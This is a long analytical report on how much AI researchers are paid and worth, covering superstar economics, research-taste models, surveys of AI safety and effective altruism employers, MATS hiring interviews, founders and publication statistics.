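Government earnings records provide firmer evidence for earlier years. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) follows 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021 by linking publication records to the earnings that American employers report for unemployment insurance. In 2015 dollars, pay at the 99th percentile rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. The gap grew fivefold, from about $294,000 to $1.5 million.

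Typical pay in industry rose much more slowly. Men's average pay rose from $120,000 in 2001–2010 to $158,000 in 2011–2021, and women's from $88,000 to $113,000, increases of about 30%. The gap probably widened because top researchers' skills became more valuable to companies, since their ability is unlikely to have pulled far ahead of ordinary researchers' in only twenty years. Pay at the top started to climb in the early 2010s, when neural networks began to win image recognition contests and technology companies were expanding their AI teams. The earnings also include company shares that researchers received as pay, so rising share prices may account for some of the increase.

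Akcigit and colleagues also found that when AI researchers left universities for industry, their earnings rose by 63% relative to those of similar researchers who moved between universities. Among scientists in all fields, the rise was 23%. People probably move to industry partly because they have good offers, so the average researcher might gain less. But the same person can evidently earn much more in a different workplace. Those who moved also published about 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents, which suggests that companies were paying for inventions they could own.

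These records end in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and do not cover the recent competition for AI researchers.

### How a small lead can earn a large premium

The superstar effect, which Sherwin Rosen described in 1981, could explain much of the pay gap even if the best-paid researchers are only slightly better than their colleagues. According to Epoch AI, the effect requires that one person's work reach a large market and that a larger amount of slightly worse work be a poor substitute for it.

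An AI researcher's improvement to a model reaches all its users at once, whereas a slightly better plumber can charge each customer slightly more but can still serve only one household at a time. ChatGPT has almost a billion users. If hiring the best candidate instead of the runner-up made it worth ten cents more a year to each user, the difference would be worth nearly $100 million a year.

Pay in other occupations fits this pattern. American actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while truck drivers at the 90th percentile earn 1.4 times as much as the median truck driver. This evidence is only suggestive, because actors may also differ more in talent and luck than truck drivers.

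Epoch AI uses a hypothetical company to show why quantity may not replace quality in AI research. The company has enough computing power for ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher gets useful insights from three of the ten, and a "merely very good" researcher from two. A second very good researcher would be worth nothing to the company, because the two would share the same ten experiments and still get two insights. If each insight is worth $20 million, the company could pay the star up to $20 million more than the very good researcher, even though the star is only 50% better at choosing experiments.

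This example assumes that researchers cannot choose better experiments by pooling their judgement. If two people make different mistakes, the experiments they both like may be more promising than those either would choose alone. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals written by an AI system, with four researchers assigned to each proposal. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher agreed only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

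If the scores follow a bell curve, 53% agreement implies a correlation of about 0.09 between two researchers' scores. If this correlation comes entirely from a shared perception of quality, and each person's errors are independent, one researcher's scores would correlate with that quality at 0.3 and the average of ten researchers' scores at 0.7. A star researcher would have to judge experiments far better than an ordinary one to choose better experiments than a committee of ten.

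But 53% is so close to chance that the researchers may not have shared any standard, and if so, averaging their judgments would not help. Agreement also differs from accuracy, since someone with exceptional taste might disagree with colleagues because the colleagues are wrong. Or the proposals may have been too similar in quality to rank.

The researchers agreed more often on clearer cases. After the researchers had discussed their scores in pairs, Baig and colleagues compared each one's revised preferences with those of people outside the pair. Agreement was 49% across all the revised preferences, 68% when the researcher felt strongly confident, and 77% on a final set of 92 comparisons that included only confident judgements with a large difference in scores. An employer who asks one or two colleagues about a candidate's research taste may therefore get little more than their personal opinion,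 unless the candidate's choices were unusually good or bad.

### Other things that companies pay for

Epoch AI lists trade secrets among the other possible reasons for high pay. A researcher who has spent years at a leading company knows which expensive experiments failed there, so a rival that hires this person can avoid repeating them. This knowledge is valuable to the new employer, but the field gains much less because somebody already had it. Unlike ability, it also loses value as it becomes outdated.

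Many of the best-paid researchers also manage teams, so their pay partly reflects their effect on other people's work. A good manager can be worth a great deal without being an exceptional researcher.

Competition between companies could raise pay even further. If a company believes that the first to automate most human work will gain $10 trillion, it should be willing to pay up to $100 million for a researcher who raises its chance of winning by one in 100,000. But if that increase comes at a rival's expense, society gains little from the hire. Epoch AI compares this to high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade slightly faster than their competitors.

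Companies may also misjudge how much researchers differ. Even if their estimates are right on average, the company that makes the highest offer has probably overestimated the candidate. If five companies estimate the same researcher's value with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 30%, the highest estimate will on average be about 35% too high. Experienced bidders can allow for this, but AI companies have had little practice with offers of tens of millions of dollars to individual researchers.

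### Estimates of the gap in ability

Forecasters who model how AI could speed up its own development need a figure for how much researchers differ. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, compares researchers by their research taste, which includes skill at learning from experiments. The model assumes that taste is lognormally distributed and that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. This implies that a researcher at the 99th percentile has 2.7 times the median taste and that the top 1% of researchers account for 2.9% of total taste. The group's earlier *Takeoff Forecast*, part of AI 2027, assumed that a company's best researcher had about three times the taste of its median one.

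Both numbers are guesses. The AI Futures Project warns that only some of its model's parameters are based on data. Twelve people surveyed gave answers consistent with a lognormal distribution, but the forecasters put little weight on the survey. The guess of 2.7 is close to the 2.9 measured for Q, the personal factor in physicists' citations, though Q may not reflect ability alone.

If these estimates are roughly right, the gap in ability is far less than a hundredfold. But a threefold gap in ability can still produce a more than threefold difference in what two hires add. In the AI Futures Project's model, research progress depends on average taste multiplied by the rate at which the company completes experiments. Extra staff raise that rate only slightly, because people working in parallel become less productive and experiments also need computing power. For example, doubling coding labour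 increases effective coding labour by only about 41%.

Suppose a company has 100 median researchers, and labour and computing power matter equally for the rate of experiments. Another median researcher then adds about 0.25% to the company's research. A researcher with 3.7 times the median taste adds the same 0.25% and also raises the average taste by 2.7%, for a total of about 2.9%, which makes them worth almost twelve times as much as another median researcher. If this researcher chose everyone's experiments, the company's research could in principle rise to 3.7 times its previous level.

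The value of extra staff depends on whether computing power or labour limits progress, which economists have not settled. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) shows that how much additional intelligence speeds up a field depends partly on how strong these bottlenecks are. If every experiment takes two months on a computer cluster, even a brilliant researcher can't get the result in one month. But the choice of experiments also matters more when they are slow and expensive.

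The value of research taste also depends on whether anyone can predict which experiments will work. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, points out that if the quality of ideas is completely random, better thinking cannot help, and progress depends only on how many ideas people can test. If there are patterns in which ideas work, a good thinker can skip many of the bad ones.

Epoch AI doubts that talent and efficiency can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, though it calls its evidence limited. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Companies with more computing power have also produced many of the best-known innovations. But this comparison cannot separate the value of computing power from that of talent, because the richest companies can also pay for the best researchers.

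A public competition provides direct measurements of individual contributions to one small problem, reducing the time needed to train a copy of GPT-2, an early language model, to a fixed level of performance. By April 2026, participants had cut this time from 45 minutes to 1.4 over 77 records, according to *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026). The average record therefore cut the time by a little over 4%. Muon, a new method for adjusting a model during training, cut it by 21%, about as much as five average records combined. A combination of known techniques cut it by 32%.

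Muon had a much wider effect outside the competition, because developers of several large models adopted it. A single good idea can reach a large market, as Rosen's theory requires. But these figures describe contributions, not people, so they don't show how often the inventors of Muon would produce something similar. Researchers who set early records also had more easy improvements available than those who set later ones.

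### When researchers find the same ideas

The value of a star researcher also depends on how many other people are looking for the same ideas. Cunningham and Shetty model research as picking apples from a tree, in order to compare people, who can reach every apple, with AI agents, which work faster but can only reach the lower ones. Each picker finds a constant fraction of the reachable apples that remain, so each additional picker finds fewer than the last. Epoch AI applied this reasoning to human researchers of equal quality and concluded that the value of adding another falls exponentially.

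The model can also describe a star and a group of very good researchers. Suppose that very good researchers can find only a share λ of the ideas in an area, while stars can find all of them. If everyone works at the same speed r, the share of ideas still undiscovered is

λ × e^(−r(V + S)) + (1 − λ) × e^(−rS),

where V and S are the years of work by very good researchers and by stars. The first term covers the ideas that both can find, and the second those that only stars can.

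Suppose an area contains 100 ideas, very good researchers can find 80 of them, and everyone finds 30% of the ideas within their reach in a year. The table shows how many new ideas one more year of work produces.

| Years of work by very good researchers so far | Ideas from another very good researcher | Ideas from a star |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 30 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 6.7 |

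In an untouched area, the star finds only 25% more ideas than the very good researcher. After very good researchers have worked there for ten years, the star finds ten times as many, although nobody's ability has changed. An employer who saw only the last row might conclude that talent is extremely unequal.

The table also helps compare hiring a very good researcher with leaving the post empty. The star always finds six more ideas than the very good researcher, but the loss from hiring nobody varies greatly. An employer who rejects the very good researcher and fails to find a star loses 24 ideas a year in an untouched area, but less than one in the crowded area.

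Stars also duplicate each other's work. If five stars have each spent a year on a previously untouched area, a sixth adds only five new ideas. This is one reason companies might pay less for each star if there were more of them.

None of these numbers comes from measurements. The model assumes that people search independently. If researchers divided an area between them, they would overlap less, and the value of each additional very good researcher would fall more slowly. The model also treats all ideas as equally valuable. If the 20 ideas that only stars can find were each worth ten times as much as the others, the star would contribute 84 points in the first year and the very good researcher 24.

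### What this means for AI safety organisations

AI safety research meets the first of Rosen's conditions, because every AI company can use the same good method for detecting deception in a model. A slightly better method could therefore prevent harm in many places. But its benefits go mostly to people who never pay for it, including people outside the companies that use it. OpenAI can sell subscriptions to ChatGPT, but an organisation that produces a safety result has no market that turns the result's value into income.

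A nonprofit's salaries therefore depend on its budget, its donors' views about fair pay and what its staff will accept. Two researchers who each earn $200,000 could produce equally valuable work, or one's work could be worth many times the other's. The size of the pay gap is thus no evidence that researchers at a nonprofit are nearly equal, or that those at an AI company differ a hundredfold in ability.

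A researcher who turns down $1 million a year from a company to earn $200,000 at a nonprofit gives up $800,000 a year. This shows how much the researcher values the job, including its freedom and colleagues, but not how much the research reduces the danger from AI. The nonprofit would need another way to estimate that, such as asking its managers what the hire is worth to them.

Companies' own safety teams pay much higher salaries, but those are hard to interpret too. A safety researcher with the skills to improve a company's models can demand roughly what that work would pay, so the salary mostly reflects the commercial value of those skills. Some safety research earns a company money by making its products more reliable. But Akcigit and colleagues suggest that commercial incentives may lead companies to neglect longer-term work on alignment and safety, and that universities are well suited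 to it.

Rosen's second condition, which concerns whether quantity can replace quality, probably applies more in some parts of AI safety than in others. On a problem that few people have studied, another very good researcher could still find many new ideas, as in the first row of the table. On a popular problem, or where a team has to wait for computing power, the choice of experiments may matter much more than the number of people. An organisation could check which situation it is in by asking whether its staff have promising projects that nobody has time for.

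The pay figures do show what it would cost to compete with companies directly. The $30 million that the best-paid researchers earn in a year would pay about 85 people $350,000 each. In the example of the 100-researcher company, a star with 3.7 times the median taste was worth about twelve ordinary hires. On those assumptions, a safety funder should not match the star's pay unless the star would also direct many other people's research.

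## What AI safety organisations say about the value of their hires

A nonprofit's salaries are a poor measure of its researchers' value, so 80,000 Hours twice surveyed leaders in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and helped popularise AI safety. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) had 38 respondents, and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) had 37. 80,000 Hours asked both groups how large a donation would make up for losing a typical recent hire for three years, during which nobody else could employ that person either.

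| Type of hire | Median in 2017 (answers) | Median in 2018 (answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | $250,000 (23) | $450,000 (26) |
| Senior | $1.0 million (24) | $3.0 million (27) |

In 2018 about a tenth of respondents valued a senior hire at $380,000 or less, and about a tenth at $20 million or more. Few respondents worked on AI safety. Only five of the 37 came from AI Impacts, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) or OpenAI, although some others, such as the two from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had colleagues who studied risks from AI. Many of the hires were not researchers. Typical junior posts included events organiser and web developer, and senior ones included founder and director of operations.

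The Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed a similar group in 2019 about the skills they needed. Gertler (2019), *EA Leaders Forum*, lists 33 respondents, including one each from DeepMind and MIRI.

In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked how much Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, should pay to add someone to the community who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million. The 90th percentile was 23 times the 10th, but this range reflects disagreement about what one capable researcher is worth, not differences between researchers. The question also did not account for whoever would otherwise have taken the job.

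80,000 Hours asked in 2017 how much more good organisations would do over three years with twice the funding or with twice as large a pool of good applicants. The median answers were 28% and 40%. If applicants' output followed a Pareto distribution with α = 2, choosing the same number of people from twice as many applicants would raise each hire's typical output by a factor of 2^(1/α), or 1.41, which is close to the median answer of 40%. But the match may be a coincidence, because this calculation assumes that organisations choose without error and that all their output comes from new hires, and a larger pool would also let some of them hire more people.

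### Why the answers were so high

An organisation can put a high value on a hire who isn't exceptional. *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (80,000 Hours, 2019) gives the example of GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose 25 or so employees directed about $100 million a year to charities. Somebody who made GiveWell's recommendations 2% more effective would add the equivalent of $2 million a year.

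A high answer may also mean that the organisation has little use for more money. Suppose a hire does as much good as $200,000 given to a well-chosen charity, but the hire's own organisation is already so well funded that each extra dollar does only a fifth as much good there. The manager would then ask for $1 million. Respondents could have considered giving the money to somebody else, but 80,000 Hours suspects that many did not, because the question was about compensating their own organisation.

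The question also concerned people whom the organisation had already found, trained and learned to trust. Replacing them would mean doing all of that again. In the discussion below *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (2018), a member of 80,000 Hours' staff guessed that a hiring process takes one month of a senior employee's time, worth five months of a junior employee's. For a junior hire who stays three years, that would be 5/36, or 14%, of the value of their work. This is too little to explain most of a $450,000 answer, but the estimate leaves out the risk that a new hire fails. If one hire in three contributes nothing, a person who is worth $450,000 after proving themselves had an expected value of only $300,000 on the day of the offer.

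Most respondents seem to have spent only a couple of minutes on their answers. In 2017 many people answered one of the harder questions with 1/x instead of x. Managers may have exaggerated the value of their own teams, or underestimated how well they would adapt to losing somebody. But they also had a reason to give low answers, because a donor who learns that staff are worth so much more than money may stop donating.

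80,000 Hours believes that real differences between candidates explain part of the high figures, especially for senior jobs that require rare combinations of skills. It also shows how management costs magnify those differences. If three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each would take up $100,000 worth of management time, their net contributions would be $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate would produce 36% more than the runner-up but contribute five times as much after management costs.

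An organisation in this position would gain nothing by hiring the weakest of the three, even though that candidate produces two-thirds as much as the best. But choosing the best candidate over the runner-up is worth only $40,000, the difference in their output. Management costs increase the ratio between two candidates' net value but don't change how much the employer gains by choosing the better one.

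One commenter on the 2018 post argued that an additional hire might add almost nothing. If a new employee produces $1 million of value but takes up senior staff time that could otherwise produce $950,000, the organisation gains $50,000, and the world gains less than that if the employee would have done something useful elsewhere. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that if one subtracts the value of every forgone alternative, all actions except the very best one look worthless. The commenter's argument is a good reason to be careful about filling a post, but it doesn't help an organisation choose between two candidates who need equal amounts of supervision.

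The person who wrote the survey question later conceded that its framing was probably a mistake. 80,000 Hours advised people not to rely on the figures when choosing a career, and drafted a replacement question. In the new version, a genie offers the manager a choice between an applicant who is as far ahead of the next-best one as the last hire seemed when hired, and a sum of money to give to any organisation. This removes hindsight and includes the runner-up in the comparison.

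### First choice or second choice

For its *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at a meeting of leaders in effective altruism. It asked them to imagine a typical hiring round and estimate how much money would make up for hiring the runner-up instead of their first choice.

| Outcome | Junior post, mean | Senior post, mean |
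|---|---|---|
| Hiring the second choice instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Leaving the post empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

By these averages, an organisation that hires its second choice gets about two-thirds of the value it would have gained from its first. This is evidence against leaving posts empty until somebody exceptional applies. The first choice's lead of about 50% is close to the typical lead of 41% under a Pareto distribution with alpha = 2. If respondents had already subtracted salaries and management time, the proportional difference in output would be smaller, as in the example of the three candidates.

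The median value of a second-choice junior candidate was $95,000, which Rethink Priorities points out may barely cover the cost of employing one. If the $95,000 is what remains after costs, the runner-up is clearly worth hiring. If it is the value before costs, many organisations would gain almost nothing from the hire.

The mean values in 2018 were $1.05 million for a junior hire and $7.4 million for a senior one, respectively 12 and 16 times the amounts managers in 2024 would need to accept their second choice. The respondents had changed, and the questions also measured different things. The 2018 question was about losing an existing employee for three years, with that person unable to work anywhere else and no allowance for a replacement. Quoting the 2018 figures as the benefit of hiring the best applicant would therefore probably overstate that benefit by a factor of ten or more.

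The newer figures are rough too. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and some found these questions confusing. Their answers typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude, so a few high answers strongly affect the means. The organisers had chosen attendees mainly for their knowledge of communications and funding, not AI safety. None of the surveys compared managers' estimates with what the hires went on to achieve, so the results show only what employers believe about their staff, though those beliefs do influence whom they hire.

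Respondents also estimated how much the whole community would gain if somebody like their typical hire joined it. These estimates were usually about five times what the post was worth to the organisation, since they covered the rest of the person's career. If that is right, a junior post is valuable partly as a way into the field, and leaving it empty may harm the field more than the organisation.

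### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

Interviews give a more detailed picture of what employers want. In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, leaders of organisations and funders. Its staff used the interviews to describe three types of worker:

- **Connectors** open new research directions by linking theory to experiments.
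- **Iterators** run experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next.
- **Amplifiers** understand the research well enough to manage people and projects or explain the work to others.

| Employer or funder | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
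| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

Academics also wanted Iterators most, but valued Connectors more than companies and small nonprofits did.

People who believe that a few researchers produce most of the value often have Connectors in mind, but few employers wanted to hire another. Most small organisations start with one Connector's idea and then need people to carry it out. Someone with a different idea might be a distraction, although most employers would have made an exception for somebody with a strong record.

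This doesn't show that Connectors add little. One reader compared the question to asking companies how many chief executives they want, since a company needs only one but may depend heavily on having a good one. MATS also could not interview people who would work at organisations that don't exist yet, and they may be the ones who would benefit most from another Connector.

Amplifiers pose a different problem in measuring marginal impact, because an organisation that added up everyone's impact would count much of its work twice. MATS staff estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. Suppose a manager and eight researchers produce eight papers a year, and the researchers could not work there without the manager. The organisation would lose eight papers if the manager left and one if a researcher left. The nine people's marginal impacts therefore add up to 16 papers,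 twice what the team produces.

MATS staff suggested crediting the manager with about half of the team's output, which would make a manager worth 2.5 to 5 employees. That figure assumes the organisation has no other way to supervise new employees. Many organisations promote managers from within, so they lose less output if they don't hire one.

The ranking in the table also reflects how many people teams need more than how important each hire is. In April 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, called managers the most important role it was hiring for, although MATS had found that company safety teams wanted Iterators most. A team could need ten Iterators and one manager and still consider the manager the more urgent hire.

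MATS acknowledged that the three types are only a rough guide, because experienced people often have the strengths of more than one. Some employers said research vision tends to go with an unwillingness to compromise. For management roles, they preferred people with good social skills and some knowledge of AI safety to people with strong opinions about what the field should do.

### Too few supervisors

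MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, describes the result as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. He found that many capable junior researchers wanted to enter the field, but organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. Employers therefore looked for people who could choose their own research questions and contribute immediately.

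Employers can be this selective even if researchers produce equally good work. Suppose a supervisor has ten hours a week for junior staff. Ben needs two of those hours, while Chloe needs five to do the same work. The supervisor could support five people like Ben but only two like Chloe, so a team of people like Ben would produce two and a half times as much. An employer who turns Chloe down may simply be short of supervisors, and might hire her if it found another.

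A commenter on the 2018 post had already drawn a similar distinction between senior and junior roles. According to the commenter, organisations wanted nearly everyone who could lead a research group or work without much guidance, because such people put little strain on managers, but had more talented applicants for junior roles than they could train. Organisations can therefore set a high bar for junior researchers and still be short of senior ones.

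A bad hire does more harm when supervisors are scarce, so employers rely on people they know. MATS Research found that the strongest signal was having worked with a candidate, or having a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. Ordinary academic references carried little weight, because professors tend to praise all their students. Fellowships are therefore important, since they let a mentor observe somebody for months. But relying on personal contact also favours people who already have contacts, and an equally good researcher from outside the community may never get a chance to show their ability. Employers suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence.

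Employers disagreed about how long a trial should be. Some found three months too short to tell whether a researcher was independent or just did well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people. If candidates' abilities follow a bell curve, the best-rated of 45 will on average be a better researcher than the best-rated of 10, as long as the shorter trial's ratings correlate with ability at least 70% as strongly as the longer trial's. This assumes that the 35 extra candidates are as good on average as the original ten. It also ignores the extra supervision they would need, which employers lack.

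Supervision was one limit on hiring, but some large organisations with enough capacity to grow could not get permission to create new posts. At leading AI companies, jobs that put safety techniques into products usually went to engineers who already worked there and knew the company's systems. An outside applicant's failure to get one of these jobs therefore shows little about their research ability.

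### What AI tools may change

Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS Research that AI had completely changed how they work within three years. They increasingly let AI agents write entire features of a program. Experienced engineers got much more out of these agents because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, while junior engineers often accepted code that somebody later had to rewrite. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems.

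Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, although in late 2025 they still mostly wanted Iterators. In the experiment where AI agents developed better training methods than experienced safety researchers did, people chose the problems and built the tests, which gives some support to this forecast.

If these employers are right, AI could narrow the relative gap between researchers while making the choice between them more important. Suppose Farah runs 20 experiments a year worth two points each and Tom runs 10 worth one point each, so Farah produces 40 points and Tom 10. AI tools then let each of them run 100 experiments of the same quality, so Farah produces 200 points and Tom 100. The ratio of Farah's output to Tom's falls from four to two because they no longer differ in speed. But the difference in their output grows from 30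 points to 100, so an employer who can hire only one of them loses more by choosing Tom.

This example assumes that AI tools help everyone equally. If they help people with good judgement more, as the interviews about engineers suggest, the relative gap could grow too. It could shrink further if AI systems also become good at choosing experiments.

The forecasts are uncertain. People interviewed in 2024 disagreed about what the field would need, and MATS did not formally check how well its 2024 findings held up. When a reader asked, the reply was that the three types still seemed useful but the emphasis was shifting. Companies still wanted Iterators, for instance, but increasingly ones with very good research taste.

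### Generalists and the training pipeline

Some organisers of training programmes argue that what AI safety lacks most is generalists, people who can manage programmes, run organisations, recruit staff or start projects. They counted about 20 research fellowships that would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and about seven fellowships for other work that would train around 300. Drawing on their own experience and conversations with about 30 senior leaders, they reported that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a generalist vacancy often attracts five or fewer, even when hundreds apply.

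The shortage depends partly on what employers mean by "qualified". The organisers include commitment to the mission and knowledge of AI safety among the requirements. They accept that experienced outsiders can do legal, financial and personnel work, but argue that people who run programmes need to understand the field to recognise good opportunities. Employers willing to teach that background would have more candidates. The organisers were recruiting generalists for a new residency when they made this argument, so they had an interest in drawing attention to the shortage.

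They did not claim that generalists achieve more than researchers. A job can be hard to fill because few people have trained for it, even if filling it would add little. But when a post attracts few suitable applicants, the runner-up may be further behind the first choice. If applicants' abilities follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations ahead of the second best, compared with 0.39 for the best of 50. An employer could therefore have more reason to insist on its first choice for a programme manager than for a researcher, even if ability varies just as much among researchers. Under a Pareto distribution, the best applicant's relative lead over the second best would be the same with three applicants as with 50.

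The organisers also believed that additional researchers bring diminishing returns, especially those outside the top 10% of research talent. They offered no data for this belief, which is a milder version of the view that only the best researchers are worth hiring.

A related criticism is that the training pipeline selects people for research ability even when the jobs don't involve research. Since research fellowships are the main way into the field, people who would be outstanding at policy or management may drop out because they are only fairly good at research. Suppose a fellowship admits the top 5% of applicants by research ability, which has a correlation of 0.3 with management ability. If both follow a bell curve, the people admitted will average about the 73rd percentile for management, compared with about the 98th if the fellowship had selected the top 5% for management directly.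 Nobody has measured this correlation among applicants to AI safety programmes, and a higher one would make the loss smaller.

Those who made this criticism cited the 2024 survey, in which Rethink Priorities asked leaders to rate the value of different skills on a seven-point scale. Leadership and strategy received the highest average, 6.8, and many technical skills scored much lower. But the question covered the whole effective altruism movement, which also works on global health and animal welfare, so an AI safety laboratory could need a different mix of skills.

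An experienced hiring manager disputed a critic's claim that an outsider with a business degree would make a better research manager than someone from a research fellowship. The hiring manager had trained technical people to be adequate managers, but could not give an experienced manager enough technical understanding to set research priorities. A former civil servant reported similar experiences, and the critic was persuaded. Their replies concern jobs in which the manager decides what researchers work on, and are less relevant to fundraising, events or communications.

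### Founders

In late 2025 Ryan Kidd, one of the leaders of MATS, argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives too little status and support to people who start organisations. He reported that applications to MATS were growing by 80% a year and applications from would-be mentors by 120%, while the number of researchers in the field was growing by only 25%. At that rate the field would be six times larger in eight years. Kidd wanted it to be 10 to 100 times larger by then, which would require growth of 33% to 78% a year. He acknowledged that he had less evidence than he would have liked and that, as a founder, he had a conflict of interest.

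These growth rates are consistent with a shortage of organisations, but they don't show that the field lacks founders. Applications could also have risen because people apply to more programmes or because AI safety jobs have become more prestigious. New organisations would still need experienced supervisors, and a founder who hired them away from existing groups might add little capacity to the field.

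Several people who replied to Kidd doubted that new founders would have the effects he expected. An experienced mentor pointed out that founders constantly make difficult judgements without a supervisor or clear feedback, and recommended gaining experience in the field before founding an organisation. Another critic argued that a founder's recruits often drift towards easier but useless problems. A third, who had helped with recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020, said the clearest effect on any participant was that one person who had been uninterested in AI safety decided to work on it, and a few months later took a job making OpenAI's models more capable.

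Kidd replied that only about 2% of MATS alumni worked at leading AI companies on making models more capable. He also argued that founders can learn on the job, and that some organisations, such as those that do advocacy or train newcomers, don't need a founder with research skills. But a funder who looks only at successful founders will overestimate what the next one is likely to achieve.

People in the same discussion disagreed about whether MATS's participants had become better or worse as the programme grew. Kidd pointed out that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and that programming test scores and mentors' ratings had risen. One critic thought participants had become worse, because many recent ones could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth rounds remembered more very impressive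 people in the fourth, but also more very incompetent ones.

If that impression is accurate, stricter selection raised the minimum standard without adding people at the top. One person's memory is weak evidence, but a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that the researchers are exceptional either, because the rate also falls when more unsuitable people apply. Kidd and his critic were also looking for different things, so they might choose quite different people as the best in the same group of applicants. Kidd said that most MATS mentors wanted people who could carry out research well, whereas the critic wanted people who understood the risks from AI and could judge what the field should work on.

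## Who has produced AI safety research, and how they came to it

Publication records show who has produced the AI safety research that appears at conferences. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers published by twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used 216 keywords from AI safety and from AI ethics, which studies harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination. They then used a language model to discard papers that matched a keyword but belonged to neither field. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

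### How many papers each author wrote

Of these authors, 4,564 (22%) had more than one paper in the collection. The other 78% had one, compared with 61% under Lotka's law. But the collection contains only part of what each person wrote, which alone raises the share of authors with one paper.

If every researcher wrote four papers, and each paper had a one-in-four chance of entering the collection, 62% of the researchers in the collection would appear only once, even though all were equally productive. The table shows the same effect on authors whose complete records follow Lotka's law.

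| Chance that a paper enters the collection | Authors with exactly one paper in it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 61% |
| 25% | 69% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 5% | 77% |

Many authors' papers probably had a low chance of being included in the collection. Only 6% of the conference papers passed the filters, so people who mainly work on other topics would have few papers in it however much they published. Papers by AI safety specialists are missing too, because Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, journals and company reports, and had no 2025 proceedings for NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences. Somebody who entered the field in 2024 has also had little time to publish a second paper. The 78% is therefore compatible with Lotka's law.

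The share of authors who appear only once can be even higher when the period is short. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) covers mathematics manuscripts from a few months of 2026 that made substantial use of AI. Of their 2,764 authors, 83.6% appeared on one manuscript and 11.4% on two, while the most active appeared on 20.

The figures for safety alone are hard to interpret. Roytburg and Miller classed authors as "pure safety" if their papers matched only safety keywords, and 13% of these 9,634 authors had more than one paper. In the mixed group, the 3,792 authors whose papers matched both safety and ethics keywords, 61% had more than one. People who write more papers are more likely to use an ethics term such as "fairness" in one of them, which moves them into the mixed group, so the pure safety group loses many of its most productive members. In the two groups combined, 73% of authors had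 only one paper.

Nobody seems to have fitted a distribution to the output of AI safety researchers. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) analysed the growth and topics of the field's literature and found a large increase in activity after 2015. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) examined 9,734 publications from AI as a whole.

The share of authors with only one paper cannot replace a fitted distribution, because very different distributions can have the same share. If the number of papers per author follows a power law and 78% of authors have one paper, the top 1% of authors hold about 15% of all authorships, counting one for each author of each paper. If each author instead has a 22% chance of writing another paper, however many they have already written, 78% still have one paper, but the top 1% hold only about 3% of authorships.

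*Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 692 papers by 2,502 authors on bias in AI systems, a field neighbouring AI safety. The median paper had 9 citations and the mean was 93.5. If citations followed a lognormal distribution with that ratio of mean to median, the top 1% of papers would hold about 44% of them. But some of the papers came out in 2015 and others in 2026, so the older ones had much longer to collect citations. The figures also describe papers, and researchers on AI bias could differ much less than their papers do. Among the physicists that Sinatra and colleagues studied, lasting differences between people explained only 18% of the variation in how well papers did.

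### How much the network depends on a few authors

Roytburg and Miller also mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with more than one paper. If a safety researcher and an ethics researcher have each written with Ben, a path through Ben connects them. The 1% of authors with the most connections, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety authors and ethics authors.

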